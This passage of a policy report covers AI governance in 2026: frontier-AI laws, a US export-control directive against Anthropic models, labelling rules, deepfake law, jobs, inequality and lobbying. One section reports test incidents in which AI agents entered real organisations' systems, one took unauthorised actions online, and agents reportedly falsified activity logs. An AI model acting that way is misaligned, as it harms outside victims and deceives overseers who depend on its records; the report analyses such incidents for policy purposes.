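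These older rules punish the attacker, but none of them requires an AI company to look for attackers among its customers. Companies do this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that some users had sought help with research that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. SB 53 would not have required a report, because misuse is reportable only if it has caused certain kinds of harm, and an attempt stopped in time has caused none of them.

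### The federal order and the June directive

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

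The scheme covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

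Anthropic and a senior official gave different reasons for the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had learned of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that it exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. The directive gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't tell whether it was justified.

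The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned the next day, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Licensing in practice

The June order says it does not create a licensing system, which would normally forbid a company to release a product until an official approves it. But Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such a system now exists. His Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), points out that the government has not published its "voluntary" framework, so the public doesn't know which models it covers or who may see it.

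Conner makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence. But two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to agree to any "voluntary" request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order in similar terms in June, so the complaint doesn't come only from liberals.

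The argument has a legal weakness, because courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute, according to an article on Just Security, a law and policy site. A developer could in theory refuse a request and sue. But Anthropic lost its models for more than two weeks, and few companies would risk losing a product for months while they waited for a judgment. "Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes how the system affects companies, though the system lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that make ordinary licensing tolerable. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to favour one party or punish a critic. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

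### Bills that have not become law

Proposals in Congress range from a ban on some kinds of AI to a narrow power to stop an AI system's release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would forbid developers to create AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, so it could cover much more than superintelligence.

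The progressive firm Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans. Respondents responded to a summary and didn't have to weigh the proposal's drawbacks, so the figure probably overstates how firm the support is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

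Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is much narrower. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A court hearing would protect companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but proving that a catastrophe is imminent could be almost impossible before a model has done any harm.

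Congress could also override existing state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order seeks federal legislation that would do so, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). If Congress passed it without equivalent duties, most of the American requirements in the table above could cease to apply.

### China and international agreements

China already requires something close to approval before release, but mainly to control what chatbots say. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The accompanying technical standard deals mostly with political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, warns of loss of control and of help with biological and other weapons, but it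 is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitor AI risks more closely but sets no detailed duties for frontier developers.

The World Internet Conference report, written by a largely Chinese team, treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It puts catastrophic risks in a separate group that needs "forward-looking assessment", because the conditions that could trigger them are poorly understood. For harms that might be irreversible, it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and keeping the means to shut a system down.

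No treaty specifically limits dangerous capabilities in AI. The closest thing to an international limit is a voluntary commitment made in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model that they couldn't keep below those thresholds. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development.

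### When models entered real systems during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets.

| Developer | What happened | First public report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
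| Anthropic | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | Meta, August |
| Anthropic | A Claude model entered a fourth organisation's system | Anthropic, 9 September |
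| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Press reports, September |

The Hugging Face case is the best test of the laws. Nobody had told the AI models to attack a real company. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, and about 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test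 designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that the models had used deception, but they wrote in July, when little information was public. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reported that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish. The state had given its view before that report came out. Whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is still open to dispute.

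EU law was no clearer. The AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline, so it might have applied. But one of the models was unreleased, and the Act mostly governs models on the market. The Commission also could not impose fines until twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure.

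Hugging Face, which was hacked, may have had a stronger legal duty to disclose the incident than OpenAI, whose models did the hacking. California requires hacked companies to disclose breaches of personal data, KQED notes, but no equivalent law required developers to tell the public that their models had hacked a company. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

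Voluntary disclosure produced a great deal of information, but the companies decided how much to share. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine whether its safeguards and response had been adequate. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. Even a company willing to disclose incidents can miss some. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, overlooked its fourth case. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents had taken over a German website in May.

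California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. As of early December, the state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The state will find it hard to prove that a company broke its own rules if those rules are ambiguous.

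### Do these laws follow researchers' order?

These laws match the priorities of expert panels much more closely than AI researchers' answers to open-ended questions. The Delphi panel gave its highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, but few of UCL's respondents named loss of control or extinction as their main worry. Three American states have passed statutes that name loss of control. No comparable statute covers AI-enabled coups, which fall under a risk the panel also rated very highly.

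The laws differ less from the concerns of UCL's respondents than they seem to, because the respondents' most common worry was malicious use, and the laws cover that too, though only in its most extreme forms. Almost nothing in SB 53 addresses voice-cloning fraud or fake sexual images, which some respondents may have had in mind.

A few laws can also matter more than many documents. Misalignment looks neglected in Hung and colleagues' count of US federal documents, which leaves out California's statute because it is a state law. That one statute binds most of the leading American developers, because they have their headquarters in California.

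### Disclosure or prevention?

The text of the American state laws supports the case that they mainly require disclosure. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. It can later loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

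Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. He believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. His concern was reasonable, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were among the most advanced in the world.

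Defenders of disclosure can answer that it changes behaviour. Before SB 53, safety frameworks were voluntary, and a company could quietly ignore its own. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because the company's framework was public and binding. Whistleblower protection also gives the state a source of information that the company doesn't control. Nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a legislature that wrote detailed technical standards in 2025 might have locked in the wrong ones.

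The incidents weaken this defence as the laws now stand, because a disclosure law can't inform the government about dangers that companies don't have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena would still rely mainly on reporting, but they would make companies report unexpected behaviour and serious security failures even if no one has been hurt. They would also give officials the power to investigate, and require regular reports on unreleased models. They want minimum standards for risk assessments too, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But New York legislator Alex Bores complains, according to Axios, that the company has worked to weaken or defeat audit requirements in other states.

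Stronger measures have drawbacks too. The June directive removed a possible danger faster than any framework could, but it cut off users who were doing nothing wrong, and it relied on evidence that Anthropic disputes. Companies can also act without an order. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, after the model reached the company's own threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. The EU's rules come closest to requiring such restraint by law, since they oblige developers to reduce systemic risks and allow much larger fines, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they could approve a company whose framework is too weak.

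## What is being done about misinformation, lost jobs and inequality?

The European Union and China have rules in force on labelling AI-generated content, and American law requires online platforms to remove fake sexual images when victims ask. These rules mostly target deliberate deception and do little about false statements that AI systems make by mistake. Governments have done much less about AI's effects on jobs and inequality, so workers who lose their jobs to AI rely mainly on general employment law and unemployment benefits.

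All three risks worry many researchers, and false information ranked highest of the three in both the UCL and AI Impacts surveys.

### Mistakes by AI systems

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a quotation or a court case, because they produce likely text without necessarily checking it. O'Donovan and colleagues counted these errors, called hallucinations, separately from misinformation, as part of a "performance" category that made up 4.0% of open answers.

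In 2025, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC checked about 3,000 answers four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Those models are now out of date, so the current rate could be much lower.

The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that most of those rules won't apply until December 2027. Older law already covers some harms from AI errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount fare. New EU liability rules treat software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 as a product, so a patient injured by defective medical software could claim compensation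 without proving negligence.

Defamation law has been less useful. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a made-up accusation of embezzlement in a ChatGPT answer. The court ruled against him partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

### Labels in Europe

The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Companies that provide AI generators must mark text, images, audio and video so that software can detect where they came from. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, so this duty has only just begun to apply to many generators.

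The rules have large exceptions. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose their deepfakes. AI-written text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* treats satire and art separately and offers publishers an optional EU icon. The code is voluntary, but according to Reed Smith, the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as a way to show compliance. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission's guidelines on the rules are also non-binding.

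Fines under the labelling rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but many governments were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March, seven months after the deadline. The delay matters less for the largest companies because the EU's own AI Office now supervises systems built on general-purpose models, according to Goodwin. No authority appears to have announced a fine under these rules by early December.

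### Labels in China

China's rules are stricter than the EU's and have been in force for longer. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect in September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn viewers when content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, which the EU doesn't require of private individuals.

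One notable gap in the measures is that a service may provide content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, as long as the service keeps records for six months. The measures also leave penalties to other laws.

Chinese authorities have enforced the labelling rules. Several cases over missing labels ended in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*). In April, regulators summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The penalties included warnings, orders to correct the problem and sanctions against the individuals responsible (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*).

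A wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That total also includes violent and vulgar material, so it doesn't measure how well the labelling rules work. The state also decides what counts as false, so it can use the same powers to remove true but embarrassing videos.

Labels on AI-generated content can't stop people from dismissing real evidence as fake, which gets easier as fakes become more common. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a police case in which a man claimed that a company's genuine video of a car drifting was AI-generated.

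### American law on deepfakes

The United States has no general federal labelling law, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

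The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform rules on 19 May and opened a website for victims' complaints. It also sent warning letters to twelve companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act doesn't ban the tools themselves, so the FTC accused the companies of giving victims no way to request the removal of images.

The EU's new ban does cover such tools, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. It applies to systems designed to make these images, and to general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the European Commission had already opened an investigation of X in January, under the older Digital Services Act, over sexual images from its Grok tool.

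Minnesota has also passed a ban on nudification technology, but xAI, which makes Grok, has sued to block it on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad. The EU's ban is easier to defend because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and exempts depictions made with consent.

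More than half of US states have passed laws about political deepfakes, but courts have blocked some of them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content because it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The case began with a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. The judge also blocked a second California law, which would have made platforms remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post.

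Laws on intimate deepfakes have a stronger legal basis than laws on election deepfakes. Several state supreme courts had already upheld bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, and a victim's loss of privacy is a clearer harm than a voter's possible confusion. A broader federal bill on reporting and removing deepfakes passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, although some senators had free-speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

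Laws that weren't written for AI can still punish some political fakes. In 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million under rules against disguising a caller's number, though a jury later acquitted him of state crimes. Fraud law also covers criminals who clone a voice to steal money. These laws help most when investigators can identify the culprit, which is hard when that person is abroad.

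| Rule | What does it cover? | Does it bind? | Is it in force? | Has an authority enforced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU labelling rules | AI content and deepfakes, but not personal use | Yes | Since August 2026; marking by older generators since December | No known fine |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Yes | Since September 2025 | Yes, with warnings and orders |
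| Take It Down Act | Intimate images, real or fake | Yes | Platform duties since May 2026 | Warning letters to twelve companies |
| US state laws on election deepfakes | Deceptive political content | Yes, unless a court blocks them | In some states | Little public evidence |

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels seem to work better on fake pictures than on arguments. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the posts.

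In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about the writer. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. This is reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph persuades people by seeming to record an event.

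Labelling a deepfake may not stop it from influencing people, even if they believe the label. In experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, participants watched deepfake videos, including confessions to crimes. Some who accepted a warning that a video was fake were still influenced by it when judging guilt.

Labels can also damage trust in accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate even when they were true. Participants in experiments always see the label, but people online may not, because a screenshot can remove the hidden data that a platform needs to add the label.

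The attention that governance gives to deliberate deception therefore matches researchers' concern fairly well, but its likely effect matches less well. The match is strongest for sexual deepfakes, which the law can have removed, and much weaker for political falsehoods in the United States and for AI systems' own mistakes everywhere.

### How many jobs has AI replaced?

Researchers disagree about how much AI has affected employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that the overall mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of technology.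 In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations.

These results can all be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market. But the Stanford result could also partly reflect higher interest rates or technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Layoff counts don't settle how many jobs are being lost to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so these cuts are around 0.3% of the annual total. The count may be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, or too low, because many employers prefer not to mention AI. It also misses jobs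 that companies never advertise because AI does the work. All this evidence is from 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at long office tasks.

### What the law offers workers

Most of the law on job losses is older than modern AI and applies whatever the cause. In the United States, companies with at least 100 employees usually have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. EU law requires employers to consult workers' representatives first. In 2025 New York added a box to its layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a cause, but no employer ticked it in the first months. The box can improve the data only if employers answer honestly.

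Unemployment benefits also don't depend on whether automation or a recession caused the job loss. In most American states they last up to 26 weeks and replace less than half of a typical worker's wages. They offer little to a graduate who can't find a first job, and a company that stops hiring junior workers doesn't have to give anyone notice. If the Stanford team is right about who is losing work, existing protections don't cover many of the people most affected.

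Governments have spent less on retraining than their speeches might suggest. Singapore is an exception. It gives citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 towards courses, and since 2025 has paid many people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. The United States had a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, but it stopped accepting new applicants in 2022, and Congress has created no equivalent for AI. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 mostly proposes studying the labour market and redirecting existing training funds.

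Some newer rules protect workers from decisions made by AI, but not from being replaced by it. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules requiring that a person, not an algorithm, make any decision to dismiss a courier or other platform worker. General employment law also applies to AI hiring tools. In 2025 an American court allowed a nationwide age discrimination case over Workday's screening software to proceed.

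Current policy on job losses addresses researchers' concerns poorly if they fear mass unemployment, but better if they expect gradual change. Existing benefits can handle a few hundred thousand extra claims, but not the permanent loss of a large share of office work.

### Taxes, benefits and inequality

AI could reduce some kinds of inequality while worsening others. In a study of about 5,000 customer service workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 15% on average and by roughly twice as much for the least experienced. That could narrow pay gaps within an occupation. But if AI replaces those workers, more of the income will go to the owners of companies and computers.

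No major economy has a special tax on AI that replaces workers. Ordinary tax rules can favour replacement. An American employer who pays someone $60,000 also owes $4,590 in payroll tax, so software that does the same job for $62,000 is cheaper only because of the tax. A tax on automation would reduce that advantage, but it would be hard to define and could discourage tools that make workers more productive. Taxing profits more would avoid having to decide which software replaces people.

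Recent policy has often moved in the opposite direction. The US tax and spending law of July 2025 cut health and food benefits and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would make the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 a year worse off on average and the richest tenth $13,600 better off. In January 2026, more than 140 countries and territories agreed to exempt American multinationals from key parts of a global minimum tax on corporate profits, which will make it harder for other governments to tax some of the largest AI companies.

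AI-specific rules address inequality less than they address misinformation or lost jobs. But general taxes and benefits already reduce income inequality by roughly a quarter in rich countries, far more than any AI law is likely to. They also work without anyone having to prove that AI caused a particular loss. If wages shrink, their continued effect will depend on governments' willingness to tax profits and wealth, and few governments have yet prepared for that.

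## Why might policy follow a different order, and should it?

Governments have passed laws on frontier AI and fake sexual images, but they have done much less about autonomous weapons, job losses and the concentration of power. Lobbying, rivalry between countries and governments' reluctance to limit their own security services probably all contribute, though the evidence doesn't show how much each one matters. A different order can be justified. Researchers know more than politicians about what AI systems can do, but they have no special authority on which harms matter most, and a government can sometimes do more to reduce a smaller risk than the largest one.

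### Lobbying by AI companies

"Regulatory capture" means that regulation comes to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that companies have more resources than the general public and more reason to influence a law. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and bring 300 million people $5 each. Its benefits ($1.5 billion) exceed its costs ($1 billion), but each company would spend millions to defeat it, and few people would write to a politician for $5.

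AI companies have access to policymakers. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites figures showing that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The team also interviewed policy experts in early 2024, and in 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as an important channel of industry influence. One researcher said that attention to text and image generators lets military, police and surveillance uses go ignored. Most interviewees didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy, although the team had approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

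Public records show who takes part in policymaking more clearly than who influences it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that technology companies supplied the overwhelming majority of participants in a series of Senate hearings on AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 examples of capture tactics in 100 news articles, often alongside claims that regulation stifles innovation. They acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the extent of capture.

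One study counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. But the team didn't test whether agencies followed anyone's advice, and companies can also make their case in private meetings.

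Companies have spent heavily on elections too, mostly through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, but their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

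Losing campaigns might still influence policy by deterring other legislators from proposing AI bills. Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI bill in New York, lost a congressional primary in June after groups spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. His loss might have this effect, but that is conjecture, and the money may not have decided the result.

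Lobbying probably does more to explain how strict AI laws are than which risks they cover. It fits the small fines in the state laws on frontier AI and the voluntary federal testing scheme. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon rejected limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, since the company in that dispute wanted those limits.

### National security and rivalry

Governments may exempt their militaries and intelligence services from AI laws because they don't want to limit their own power. The exemptions in European, American and Chinese rules are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. EU legislators also had a legal reason, since member states are responsible for national security.

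Rivalry also gives governments a reason to avoid binding limits. Two countries might both prefer that neither build autonomous weapons, yet each may build them for fear that the other will. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he worries that China would gain an advantage. Wei and colleagues heard that companies regularly use the same argument against regulation. Companies may make this argument for profit, but that doesn't show that it is wrong or that a president who makes it is insincere.

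Rivalry explains the lack of international limits on weapons and frontier AI much better than it explains domestic policy. China competes with the United States but has stricter labelling rules than Europe. The US government also cut off two leading American models in June, despite the race with China.

### Precise harms, older laws and sudden events

Some risks are easier to write into law than others. American law requires platforms to remove a fake sexual image within 48 hours of a valid request, and a court can check whether they did. It would be much harder to define an offence of weakening people's shared understanding of the facts. This difference could plausibly explain why policy follows a different order, but that is largely conjecture, and it doesn't account for every neglected risk. A legislature could reduce inequality by changing a few tax rates, for example, but it is hard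 to agree on who should pay.

Part of the mismatch is only apparent, because older laws already cover risks such as discrimination. But those laws may do little if nobody applies them to new technology. Philanthropic funders told Wei and colleagues that companies had broken existing rules for years while enforcers didn't understand what was happening, and gave Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements as an example.

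Disasters can also determine what governments regulate. Birhane and colleagues point to thalidomide, a drug that caused deaths and birth defects in thousands of babies and led governments to tighten drug testing. The EU's ban on "nudify" tools may be a smaller example, since legislators adopted it after sexual images from Grok prompted an investigation. If sudden events drive policy, governments will tend to address gradual harms such as inequality later, which fits the record so far.

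But an event is neither necessary nor sufficient for new rules. California passed its law on catastrophic risks in 2025, before AI models broke into real companies during tests. The deaths at the school in Minab have not led to any binding international rule on AI targeting.

### What experts and the public want

Voters' priorities could also pull policy away from researchers'. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 scenarios, from biased decisions to extinction. Participants estimated how likely each was within "a decade or two" and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

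Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did. The two groups broadly agreed that existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage. Voters were more worried than experts about misuse, such as terrorist attacks, even after accounting for their higher ratings overall.

More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks. About 15% of experts and 26% of voters preferred to leave this to AI companies, and the rest chose national governments. Voters were much keener than experts to slow or pause AI development. The expert results are shaky because the team emailed 8,000 people to get its 120 participants. The international option also combined treaties with non-governmental organisations, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted binding rules.

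In 2024, before Trump's second term, the Pew Research Center made a larger comparison, surveying 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences and 5,410 American adults (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The table also includes results from a companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

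| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
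| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public wanted similar amounts of regulation but would probably have disagreed about what it should do first. Their largest disagreement in the table was over jobs. Experts were less worried, even though 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers within twenty years, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may have expected displaced drivers to find other work, or may have worried less because their own jobs seemed safe.

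Polls from 2026 suggest that the public wants binding rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave that much importance to competing with China. A CBS News poll in September found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

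The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between policies in June:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
- Required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%.
- Only 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

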